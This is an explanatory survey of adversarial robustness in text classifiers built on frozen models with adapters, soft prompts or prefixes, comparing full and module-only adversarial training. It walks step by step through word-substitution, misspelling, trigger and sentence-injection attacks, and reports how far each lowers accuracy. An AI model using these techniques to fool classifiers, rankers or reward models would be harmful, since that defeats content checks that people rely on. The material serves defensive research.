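# Adversarial training of adapters and soft prompts in text classifiers

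## Frozen language models, trainable modules and attacks on text

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as positive or negative for a film review, or one of four topics for a news story. Developers usually start from a pretrained language model, a neural network already trained to predict words in a large body of text, and adapt it with labelled examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the network. It works well, but it requires a complete new copy of the model for each task. The alternative is to freeze the pretrained weights and train only a small added module, so that many tasks can share one model.

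An attacker can often flip the label predicted by either kind of classifier by swapping a few words for near-synonyms or misspelling one, even though a human reader would still give the original label. A common remedy is adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs altered to raise its loss and normally updates all the weights. Mostly between 2021 and 2024, several groups tried updating only the module. This is attractive because the defence would then be a file of a few megabytes attached to a shared model. It is still unclear whether this protects a classifier as well as adversarial training of the full model does, and whether protection learned on one dataset holds on another. The answers depend on how much a module can change inside a model and on what an attack score measures.

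### Adapters, soft prompts and prefixes

The models are transformers, which turn each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, its embedding, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, in which each position gathers information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each position separately. BERT-base, a Google model from 2018 and a standard target for attacks on text, has 12 layers, a hidden size (the length of its internal vectors) of 768 and about 110 million weights.

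An adapter is a small bottleneck network inserted in each layer. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, brought the idea to language models. Leaving out bias terms, their adapter takes a vector h and computes

h′ = h + W_up · σ(W_down · h)

The matrix W_down reduces the d numbers of h to a much smaller number m, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and W_up expands the result back to d numbers. Because h also appears on its own, the adapter adds a correction to the frozen layer's output. Houlsby and colleagues start both matrices near zero, so the untrained adapter leaves h almost unchanged and the model begins training from its pretrained behaviour. They found that training could fail if the adapter initially changed h too much. They put two adapters in each layer, one after the attention part and one after the feed-forward part, and also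 trained the layer-normalisation parameters and the final classification layer.

With m = 64 and d = 768, the two matrices in each adapter hold 2 × 64 × 768 = 98,304 weights, and the biases add 64 + 768 = 832, for a total of 99,136 parameters. Twenty-four adapters have 2,379,264 parameters, roughly 2% of the number in BERT-base. On clean text, adapters perform almost as well as full fine-tuning. Houlsby and colleagues tested both methods with the larger BERT model on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, and reached an average score of 80.0 with adapters and 80.4 with full fine-tuning. Later designers often kept only one adapter per layer, which didn't reduce performance according to the survey *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models* (2024), so "adapters of width 64" can mean half as many parameters.

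*LoRA* (2021) introduced a related module that adds trainable low-rank matrices to each layer of the frozen model without causing delay at run time.

A soft prompt replaces a written instruction before the input with trainable vectors, and leaves the model's layers unchanged. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) represents an input of n tokens as a matrix with one embedding per row and adds p rows on top for the prompt. Training changes only those p rows, which need not match the embedding of any real word. For T5-XXL, which has 11 billion weights, a prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers. Prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning at that size but fell short of it on smaller models. BERT-base is about a hundredth as large, so a soft prompt there may well perform worse than full fine-tuning even without an attack.

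Prefix-tuning, introduced in *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021), places trainable vectors at every layer. In a layer's attention, each position has a key and a value, and other positions take in a mixture of the values, weighted by how well they match the keys. A prefix adds key-value pairs that belong to no word but that the real positions can draw on. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, with keys and values of 1,024 numbers each, so a prefix of length 10 holds 10 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 491,520 numbers, or just under 2 MB at four bytes each. *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* (Yang and Liu, 2022) used this configuration and stored 1.9 MB per task, compared with 725 MB for a fully fine-tuned copy of the model. A soft prompt of the same length in the same model would hold only 10,240 numbers.

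Training a prefix can involve more parameters than are stored. Li and Liang found that optimising a prefix directly was unstable, so they generated it from a smaller matrix through an auxiliary network, trained both, and discarded the network after training.

An adapter changes the vector at every position, so in principle it can correct the representation of an unfamiliar word at that word's own position. A soft prompt or prefix acts only through attention, by adding vectors that the other positions can attend to.

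### How the attacks work

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the usual example of a word substitution attack. The attacker needs no access to the model's weights, only the ability to submit texts and read the predicted label and its confidence scores.

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score for the correct label drops. If the deletion alone flips the label, add the rise in the new label's score. Sort the words by the result and discard stop words such as "the" and "when".
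2. Take the highest-ranked word and look up its 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors built so that synonyms lie close together. Keep those that clear a similarity cut-off and have the same part of speech.
3. Try each remaining candidate in the text. Reject any that pushes an automatic sentence-similarity score below a threshold, and submit the others to the model.
4. If any candidate flips the label, choose the one with the highest similarity score and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that most reduces the model's confidence in the correct label, and return to step 2 with the next word.

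In one film review, the attack changed the prediction by replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". Jin and colleagues reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing 6.1% of the words on average. Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking in step 1. On Movie Reviews, a set of single-sentence reviews, BERT's accuracy was 11.5% under the full attack but 68.3% when the researchers changed the same share of words picked at random.

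Other attacks vary the source of the replacements, or go below the level of the word:

- PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) substitutes words greedily, using synonyms from the WordNet database, with no similarity check afterwards.
- BERT-Attack, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, takes its replacements from BERT itself, which proposes words that fit the context.
- DeepWordBug, by Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, misspells the most important words, so that "Team" becomes "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam".
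- VIPER swaps characters for ones that look similar, without consulting the model at all.
- TextBugger combines word substitutions with character edits.
- Universal triggers are short strings of tokens, found by gradient search, that the attacker puts in front of every input.

Yang and Liu give an example of a TextBugger attack on a prefix-tuned GPT-2. The model correctly classified "One from the heart" as positive but classified "One from te hart" as negative. A reader can easily understand the misspelled version, but the model receives different tokens because its vocabulary doesn't link "hart" to "heart". In their example of a universal trigger, putting the words "lifts mates who" before a review that called a film "just filler" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

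### What the scores measure

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after the attack has run, with the inputs it got wrong from the start counted as wrong. Attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted, and attackers normally attempt only the inputs that the model first gets right. In that case

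attack success rate = 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ clean accuracy)

Jin and colleagues' figures fit the formula. On Yelp restaurant and business reviews, their attack reduced an older recurrent network's accuracy from 96.0% to 2.1%, and they report a success rate of 97.8%.

The conversion matters because papers use different measures. *Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters* (Han, Pang and Wu, 2021), for instance, reports robustness as attack success rate. If an attack lowers one classifier's accuracy from 90% to 45% and another's from 70% to 35%, its success rate is 50% against both, but the first classifier is more accurate both with and without the attack. Reporting the success rate without the clean accuracy can therefore hide this difference.

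A larger source of confusion is whether the attack ran live. A live attack searches for altered texts that fool the model under test, and stops only when that model makes a mistake or the search runs out of options. A static adversarial set reuses altered texts that were generated earlier, often against another model. Jin and colleagues report results for both, with the same attack and dataset. BERT's accuracy on IMDB was 13.6% under live TextFooler, but 90.2% on texts that had fooled a convolutional network and 87.9% on texts that had fooled a recurrent one, both close to its clean accuracy.

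The reason is that TextFooler stops at the first version of a text that crosses the target model's decision boundary, so the result may not fool a model with a slightly different boundary. Retraining a model also moves its boundary, so a static set made against the undefended version may not fool the retrained one. Transfer is sometimes stronger. On SNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT scored 67.7% and 59.3% on texts made for two other models, and 4.0% when TextFooler attacked it directly.

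Researchers still use static sets of adversarial texts because live attacks are slow. TextFooler needed an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review against BERT. At that rate, the full test set of 25,000 reviews would take about 28 million queries; Jin and colleagues tested it on a sample of 1,000. A static set also lets researchers test every defence on the same texts. But a high score on a static set is weak evidence that a classifier would withstand an attacker who can query it.

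### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

All these scores rest on the assumption that the altered text still deserves its old label. Jin and colleagues checked this with human raters, who gave original and altered film reviews the same label 92% of the time and scored their similarity at 0.91 out of 1. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), by contrast, found in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning.

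Hauser and colleagues ran four attacks against BERT on 1,000 test texts each from AG News (short news items in four topics) and Yelp. The attacks were TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE, which, like BERT-Attack, draws its candidate replacements from a masked language model. For each attack, crowdworkers rated 100 pairs of original and replacement words without context, and another 100 substitutions with a little of the surrounding text. They rated how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. A substitution counted as valid if its average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree").

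An attack usually changes several words, so they then estimated how often all the substitutions in a text would be valid. If a share p of single substitutions is valid, all i substitutions in a text are valid with probability p^i. They averaged this probability over the numbers of changes that each attack made. For TextFooler, p is 24% in context, so the probability is about 6% for two changes and 1.4% for three.

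| Attack | Success rate, AG News | Success rate, Yelp | Single substitutions valid in context | Successful attacks valid (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 90.5% | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 92.2% | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 93.5% | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 31.5% | 3% | about 1% |

The multiplication treats substitutions as independent, which Hauser and colleagues concede is false. They think it overestimates how many attacks pass, partly because readers become less tolerant as changes accumulate. It could also underestimate the number if good substitutions tend to occur together in the same texts. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the broad finding does not depend on them. Even if every TextFooler attack changed only one word, about three quarters would fail the test.

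Both sets of raters can be right. Hauser and colleagues point to how the texts were presented. People who compare two long texts that differ in a few words tend to call them similar, whereas the workers in their study saw the changed word highlighted. The raters also answered different questions. Changing a "powerful" film to a "short" one alters a review's meaning but perhaps not its verdict, and a sentiment classifier only has to get the verdict right. The 96–99% figure is therefore evidence that these attacks are a poor test of whether a classifier can cope with genuine synonyms, not that nearly all the labels are wrong.

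Part of the problem is that TextFooler compares each new version of the text with the previous altered version rather than the original, so small permitted changes can add up to a large one. When Hauser and colleagues compared each version with the original instead, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. When they also used stricter similarity thresholds, it fell to 7.5% on AG News and 11.1% on Yelp.

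The replacements also tend to be rare. On AG News, the words TextFooler removed occurred a median of 736 times in the training data, and the words it inserted occurred a median of 18 times. A classifier can fail on such a text just because the inserted word was rare in its training data. Consistent with this, Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on texts in which important words were randomly replaced with neighbours in the synonym vectors. They ran no attack during training, yet TextFooler's success rate dropped to 52.4% on AG News and 29.8% on Yelp.

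Low accuracy under word substitution does not show that faithful paraphrases break a classifier, and a gain after adversarial training may come partly from exposure to odd vocabulary. Comparing two classifiers under the same attack still makes sense, as long as the conclusion is limited to that kind of damage to the text. Misspellings preserve meaning more reliably, since a reader of "te hart" can usually recover the original.

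Ordinary BERT classifiers are still vulnerable by these measures. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) used a genetic algorithm to attack them. It keeps a population of candidate texts, each defined by a list of word replacements, and recombines and mutates the more promising ones until one changes the predicted label or the algorithm reaches its generation limit. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5% on Movie Reviews, with about 21% of the words changed, and from 95.1% to 73.2% on AG News, with about 12% changed. Under BAE, the comparison attack, accuracy was 36.5% on Movie Reviews and 81.6% on AG News.

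TextFooler had already reduced BERT's accuracy further in 2019, to 11.5% on Movie Reviews and 12.5% on AG News, though with a different implementation and, on AG News, far more words changed. The objection about meaning also applies to the newer attack. Singh and colleagues measured similarity with an automatic sentence encoder and no human raters, and their attack sometimes replaced "the" with "per" or Melbourne with another Australian city. In the study by Hauser and colleagues, BAE's substitutions had to meet a strict similarity threshold from the same encoder, but still received the lowest human ratings of the four attacks. The targets were a convolutional network, a recurrent network and BERT, all designs from 2018 or earlier, so the results do not carry over directly to classifiers built on the much larger models of 2026.

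## How adversarial training works on text when all weights are trained

Researchers first developed adversarial training for image classifiers, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats it as robust optimisation, choosing the weights that give the lowest loss on the worst permitted version of each input. Most adversarial training of language models works on word embeddings, because they can be changed slightly and the words themselves cannot.

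### The min-max objective

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, write the objective for text as

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

Here X is the matrix of an input's word embeddings, y is its correct label, f_θ is the classifier with weights θ, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training data. The perturbation δ has the same shape as X, so it can shift every token's vector. Its size ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε keeps the perturbed embeddings within a distance ε of the originals. The inner maximization is an attack in embedding space, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed embeddings that the attack finds.

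No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it, and one training update runs as follows:

1. Start with a small random δ.
2. Run the classifier on X + δ and work backwards from the loss to get g, the gradient with respect to δ. This is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Take a step of length α in that direction, so that δ becomes δ + α · g/‖g‖.
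4. If δ now lies outside the ball, project it back by shrinking it to length ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been K steps. Then hold δ fixed and update the weights to lower the loss: θ ← θ − τ · ∇_θ L(f_θ(X + δ), y), where τ is the learning rate.

For example, take a single word with a two-number embedding, X = (0.50, −0.20), and set ε and α to 0.10. Suppose δ starts at (0.01, 0.06) and the gradient is (4, 3), which has length 5. The step adds 0.10 × (0.8, 0.6) to δ and gives (0.09, 0.12), which has length 0.15. Projection multiplies this by 0.10/0.15 and gives (0.06, 0.08). The classifier then trains on (0.56, −0.12) with the original label.

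### What changes when only a module is trained

For module-only training, split the weights into the frozen pretrained weights θ₀ and the module's parameters φ. The objective becomes

min_φ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_{θ₀,φ}(X + δ), y) ]

Steps 1 to 4 stay the same, but step 5 now updates φ and not θ₀. The gradient g still has to pass from the loss back through every layer to the embeddings, because freezing a layer only stops the optimiser from changing its weights. The attack during training is therefore no weaker, and the inner loop takes about as much compute as before.

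Training only an adapter or soft prompt is a limitation if a frozen layer turns a small shift in the embeddings into a large change in later layers. Full training can adjust that layer directly, whereas an adapter or soft prompt has to compensate for its effect.

For a given network, training φ alone cannot reach a lower minimum of this objective than training θ and φ together, because the joint search includes every solution that training φ alone could find. If training only the module produces a classifier that is more robust on new texts, it must be because that classifier generalises better or because full training failed to find a good solution.

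### PGD, FreeLB and InfoBERT

PGD with K steps needs K forward and backward passes to build the perturbation, whereas ordinary training needs one of each per update. FreeLB also uses these K passes to train the weights, since each backward pass that computes the gradient for δ can also compute the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. It averages the weight gradients from all K steps and updates the weights once, as if the batch contained K slightly different copies of each text.

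Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to improve accuracy on unaltered text and explicitly set security aside. It raised BERT-base's average score on the GLUE tasks from 78.3 to 79.4, whereas adversarial training of image classifiers usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Later papers use FreeLB as a robustness baseline even though it was not designed for that purpose.

*InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adds two terms to the training loss. Both use mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term limits how much each token's vector at the embedding layer reveals about the token, to remove detail that an attacker could exploit. The second uses the gradient on each word to rank words by how easily an attack could exploit them. It leaves out the most exploitable words and the least exploitable, which tend to be stop words and punctuation,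 and increases the mutual information between the remaining words and the representation of the whole sentence. InfoBERT can be used with ordinary training or with FreeLB.

Wang and colleagues tested these methods on static adversarial sets, made by running TextFooler against BERT-large and RoBERTa-large (RoBERTa is a more thoroughly pretrained relative of BERT). On the SNLI texts made against BERT, an undefended BERT scored 0.0%, FreeLB 46.6%, and FreeLB with InfoBERT 50.8%. An undefended RoBERTa scored 56.6% on the same texts, but it is both a stronger model and a different one from the model attacked. The gains were much smaller on ANLI, an inference dataset written by hand to fool such models. Without training on ANLI, BERT scored 26.5% with ordinary training, 27.4% with FreeLB, and 28.2% with both methods.

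A perturbation can also raise the loss without much changing the output of the language model's layers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, measured how far embedding-space attacks moved BERT's output before the final classifier. On HellaSwag, a commonsense task, the attack moved that output no more than random noise did, and adversarial training lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. On SST-2, a film-review sentiment dataset, the attack moved it much further and accuracy rose by 1.2 points. If an attack fools only the final classifier, the layers beneath it learn little from the training, and an adapter or prefix inside those layers would presumably learn little too.

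### Why a misspelling can fall outside the ball

Zhu and colleagues call their embedding-space adversary "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can shift embeddings in ways that no text can produce. This is true only for edits that stay inside the ε-ball. Replacing a word changes its embedding to another word's, which may be more than ε away.

Misspellings pose a further problem because they can change the number of tokens. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, show that BERT's tokenizer keeps "nature" as one token but splits "natuee" into three: "nat", "ue" and "e". In their example sentence, four mistyped letters turned 13 tokens into 17. The perturbed matrix X + δ always has as many rows as X, so no δ can turn the correct sentence into the mistyped one. The extra tokens also shift the positions of later words, while FreeLB leaves position information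 unchanged. Some typos keep the number of tokens the same. For example, BERT has a token for "abd", but its embedding is not guaranteed to be near that of "and".

*Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) describes the same obstacle for attackers. Misspelling a word can change its number of tokens ("Boston" is one token and "bosfon" is three), so the method first splits correctly spelled words into more pieces. This keeps the tokens consistent while a gradient-based attack edits the characters.

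The alternative is to train on rewritten text, which the tokeniser processes as it would at test time. This covers real edits, but the search is slower, and the classifier is trained only on the edits the search produces. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tried two versions on a BERT sentiment classifier with a clean accuracy of 90.3%. An attacker who could add, drop, swap or mistype one character reduced accuracy to 45.8%. Adding randomly misspelled copies to the training data lowered accuracy under the same attack further, to 41.0%. Repeatedly attacking the current model and adding the successful misspellings gave 47.0%. Both classifiers had low training error but failed when the attacker misspelled words that had not been misspelled in training. A separate word-recognition model placed in front of the classifier raised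 accuracy under attack to 75.0%.

Kumar and colleagues found a similar result with random typos. When they replaced 5% of characters with characters from neighbouring keys in both the training and test data, BERT's F1 score on IMDB still fell from 0.93 to 0.79.

Training on misspellings can work much better than this. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained BERT-base on SST-2, searching during training for the most damaging single-character edit to each text. They used their own attack, Charmer, which tests many positions and characters, and a loss that also penalises differences between the predictions on the original and edited texts. One-character attacks succeeded 64.0% of the time against the ordinary classifier and 20.3% of the time against the adversarially trained one. Clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to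 87.2%, but accuracy under attack, calculated from these figures, rose from about 33% to 69%. The stronger search may explain why this worked where Pruthi and colleagues' attempt failed, although the loss and the training data also differed.

The training did not protect against word substitutions. TextFooler succeeded 95.2% of the time before and after it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also trained BERT with TextGrad, an attack that uses gradients to choose replacement words. This cut TextFooler's success rate to 71.4%, but one-character attacks still succeeded 67.3% of the time, about as often as before, and clean accuracy fell to 80.9%.

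### Forgetting, and the case for freezing weights

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that adversarial training is a poor fit for pretrained models because it makes them forget the general features of language they learned in pretraining. Adversarial inputs look unlike the pretraining text, so learning to classify them moves the weights far from their starting point. Adversarial training also usually takes more passes through the data, which moves the weights further. Losing the general features is especially harmful because they help prevent overfitting, to which adversarial training is prone.

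Their direct evidence is that the distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights kept growing throughout adversarial training on IMDB, and ended up larger when they emphasized robustness more. This fits their argument but doesn't prove it, because weights can change a lot without the model losing anything useful.

Their remedy, Robust Informative Fine-Tuning (RIFT), keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model beside the one in training. It adds a loss term that is low when the trained model's features of an altered text can be used to pick out the frozen model's features of the original text from a batch of texts with the same label. To keep this loss low, the trained model has to retain information that the pretrained one had. The comparison is limited to texts with the same label because a contrastive loss of this kind spreads features apart, and spreading them across all the texts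 would work against the separation of the classes. Without that restriction, accuracy on IMDB under the Genetic attack (an earlier evolutionary word-substitution attack) was 76.1% instead of 77.2%.

The baseline for RIFT was already a strong form of adversarial training. Instead of a ball, it searches mixtures of the embeddings of each word's listed synonyms. Dong and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset, with these results for BERT-base:

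| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Under Genetic | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Ordinary | 93.1% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| IMDB | Adversarial | 78.1% or 74.6% | 74.8% | 68.3% |
| IMDB | Adversarial with RIFT | 78.3% | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| SNLI | Ordinary | 89.2% | 40.1% | 19.4% |
| SNLI | Adversarial | 79.4% | 75.7% | 72.9% |
| SNLI | Adversarial with RIFT | 80.5% | 77.5% | 74.3% |

Dong and colleagues report two clean accuracies for the IMDB baseline. The lower one is below the accuracy under the Genetic attack, which is impossible if both were measured on the same texts, so the higher one, 78.1%, is more plausible. If it is correct, RIFT raised clean accuracy by 0.2 points. RIFT also raised accuracy under attack by 1.4 to 2.4 points across the two datasets. If RIFT repairs forgetting, then forgetting accounts for only a small part of the 15-point drop in clean accuracy that adversarial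 training caused on IMDB.

The argument supports freezing the pretrained weights, because training then can't overwrite the information they contain, and removing the module restores the original model exactly. But a module can still change what the network computes, and Dong and colleagues note that the distance between two models' weights is an imperfect guide to the difference between their outputs. They also tested a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, which is a mild form of freezing. On IMDB, it raised BERT's accuracy under the PWWS attack from 68.3% to 69.1% and lowered it under the Genetic attack from 74.8% to 73.9%. Freezing is a much stricter constraint, and these results don't settle whether it would do better.

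### How well full adversarial training works now

In newer tests, embedding-space training looks weak against word substitution. Wang and Lin (2025) compared eight defences on six datasets in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*. For the four classification datasets, they ran TextFooler and TextBugger live on the entire test sets against BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa (another relative of BERT) and the newer embedding model BGE-M3. The table gives BERT's accuracy on three of these datasets, including MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. The training times are for RoBERTa on SST-2, relative to ordinary training.

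| Training | SST-2, clean | SST-2, TextFooler | Movie Reviews, TextFooler | MRPC, TextFooler | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 6.6% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 1× |
| PGD | 92.6% | 8.7% | 12.9% | 9.9% | 6.3× |
| FreeLB | 92.0% | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 2.6× |
| TTSO++ | 91.8% | 43.3% | 38.1% | 42.5% | 1.1× |

PGD sometimes did harm. On Movie Reviews it reduced DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 9.9% to 5.4%.

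TTSO++, Wang and Lin's own method, uses no attacks during training. It divides the classifier's raw scores by a large number, the temperature, before computing the training loss, and adjusts the temperature to the model's uncertainty on each text. Its gains call for some caution. Wang and Lin cite earlier work showing that badly calibrated confidence scores can hide the small changes that guide an attack and so make a model look more robust than it is. They regard temperature scaling during training as a cure for this problem, but they ran both attacks at default settings, and an attacker who first rescaled the scores might do better.

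The poor results for PGD and FreeLB may be partly due to the settings. Wang and Lin used five steps of 0.03, an initial perturbation size of 0.05 and a radius of 1. If the steps follow Zhu and colleagues' formula, the perturbation's length can be at most 0.05 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.20, a fifth of the permitted radius. Training against such small perturbations may smooth the classifier a little without preparing it for a replaced word.

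This probably explains part of the gap between these results and those of Dong and colleagues, whose baseline nearly doubled accuracy under the Genetic attack. Their perturbations followed real synonyms, their attacks used a fixed substitution list, and their classifiers lost far more clean accuracy. "Full adversarial training" can therefore mean anything from a mild regulariser to a defence that substantially lowers clean accuracy, and matching a FreeLB baseline is a much easier test for a module than matching a synonym-based one.

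Protection against one kind of attack also often fails to carry over to another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied this in models that give a text a score instead of a label: retrievers and rerankers, which find and order search results, and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers. An editing attack succeeds if it makes an irrelevant passage rank first or a rejected answer outscore the preferred one. The attacker could try 256 altered texts per step for up to 512 steps, a far larger budget than usual, so success rates are high throughout.

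Tamber and colleagues trained against simple character and word edits, against HotFlip (which uses gradients to choose token swaps), with one-step PGD on embeddings, and against content injection. In sentence injection, the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the score goes up at all. Attack success rates against the reranker, a model with 0.6 billion weights, were as follows:

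| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Swaps proposed by a language model | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% |
| Simple edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% |
| HotFlip | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% |
| PGD | 91.1% | 97.6% | 94.9% | 20.1% |
| Injection | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| All four combined | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.3% |

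Training against edits or swaps did not make the reranker more resistant to injection, and training against injection made it slightly easier to fool with edits. Some of the gains from adversarial training are clearer in the number of steps an attack needs than in its success rate. HotFlip attacks took an average of 62 steps against the ordinary reranker and 178 against the one trained on HotFlip swaps. Protection transferred better between attack types in reward models, where injection training cut the success rate of simple edits from 93.3% to 85.0%, a larger drop than PGD training produced.

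These models are not classifiers, and raising a score slightly is easier than flipping a label. The closest equivalent attack on a classifier is probably a universal trigger, which also adds text without changing the original words. The gain in robustness did not reduce the reranker's quality on ordinary searches. Its average score on a standard ranking measure was 61.5 with ordinary training and 62.4 with all four methods combined.

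## Whether freezing the model gives robustness without adversarial training

Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the model's weights, so it could cause the same forgetting that Dong and colleagues attribute to adversarial training. A classifier built on frozen weights might therefore withstand attacks better than a fine-tuned one, even if neither is adversarially trained. If so, part of the robustness that later papers attribute to adversarially training an adapter or soft prompt could come simply from using one.

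### Adapters trained on ordinary text

Han and colleagues claim that adapters in a frozen model give robustness without adversarial training. They inserted adapters into BERT-base and trained them in two stages while the pretrained layers stayed frozen. The adapters first learned to predict masked words in the task's own texts, which needs no labels, and then learned the classification task. BERT itself learned by predicting masked words, so Han and colleagues expected the first stage to help the adapters fit its features better.

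The extra stage improved results on unaltered text. On CoLA, a grammaticality task scored by a correlation coefficient, adapters scored 49.2 without the stage and 64.9 with it, while ordinary full fine-tuning scored 56.5. The differences were much smaller on SST-2, where adapters reached 92.0% accuracy without the stage and 92.8% with it, and full fine-tuning reached 92.3%.

Han and colleagues' evidence on robustness is a single graph. They ran the PWWS attack on SST-2 against BERT with and without adapters, and plotted its success rate against the number of epochs of masked-word training. Neither model had any adversarial training. The attack succeeded less often against the model with adapters, but they report no numbers in the text.

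They suggest overfitting as the explanation. A model that can adjust all its weights may fit the training texts too closely, so that a small change in the input produces a large change in the prediction. An adapter has far fewer weights to adjust and should overfit less. This fits their finding that results on RTE, a small inference dataset, varied much less across ten training runs with adapters than without, although the benefit shrank on the much larger MNLI. But that finding concerns stability across training runs, which is a different property from robustness to changes in the input.

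The two models also differed in their training settings, with the adapters trained for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 1e-4 and the full model for 10 epochs at 2e-5. These settings don't obviously favour the adapters, because adapters usually need a higher learning rate and longer training should encourage overfitting. They could still affect the result, because longer training tends to make a classifier more confident, and PWWS chooses words based on changes in that confidence. Testing the overfitting explanation would require varying the number of trainable weights and checking whether robustness falls as the gap between training and test accuracy grows. The graph compares only two models and does not show that gap.

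Learning rates alone can determine which method scores higher. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a 400-million-parameter encoder that labels chatbot prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 training runs for each method. At the usual learning rates, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. When they chose both rates by the same search, full fine-tuning scored 84.1% and LoRA 84.4%. These accuracies are for ordinary prompts, but results under attack are probably at least as sensitive to the settings.

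### The opposite result with prefixes

Yang and Liu also ran PWWS on SST-2, with the default settings of the same attack toolkit, and found that the frozen model was less robust than the fully fine-tuned one. They adapted GPT-2 medium by prefix-tuning and by full fine-tuning on ordinary text. Besides the attacks already described, they used SCPN, which paraphrases whole sentences without querying the model.

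| Accuracy on SST-2 | Full fine-tuning | Prefix-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| PWWS | 24.8% | 16.6% |
| TextBugger | 17.7% | 8.8% |
| VIPER | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| SCPN | 30.2% | 31.6% |
| Universal trigger | 23.9% | 5.1% |

By Han and colleagues' measure, the PWWS attack succeeded about 74% of the time against the fully trained model and 82% against the prefix-tuned one. Under attack, the fully trained model classified 451 of the 1,821 test sentences correctly, and the prefix-tuned model 303. That gap is too large to be explained by the chance selection of test sentences, though Yang and Liu don't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs. Adversarial training raised the prefix-tuned model's accuracy under PWWS to only about 31%.

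Yang and Liu think prefixes are hard to optimise because so few parameters have to learn the whole task. The prefix needed 100 epochs, compared with 9 for full fine-tuning. If they are right, training so few parameters can reduce robustness, although Han and colleagues expected it to help.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to overfitting here. The prefix has about 71 parameters for each of the 6,920 training sentences, and the training loss fell to about 0.06, so the prefix fitted those sentences closely. A hundred passes through the same data may have made it less robust.

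This refutes the general claim that training fewer parameters makes a classifier more robust. The result for adapters could still hold, because the pretrained models differ and so do the modules, since a prefix acts only through attention.

LoRA gives a closer comparison with adapters because it also changes the computation inside each layer. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned three models on IMDB with and without it. They then attacked each model with word substitutions, using its gradients to find influential words and to choose the replacements that should raise the loss most. Freezing the weights made almost no difference:

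| Attack success rate on IMDB | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| T5, 770 million weights | 83.5% | 83.1% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion weights | 18.5% | 18.6% |
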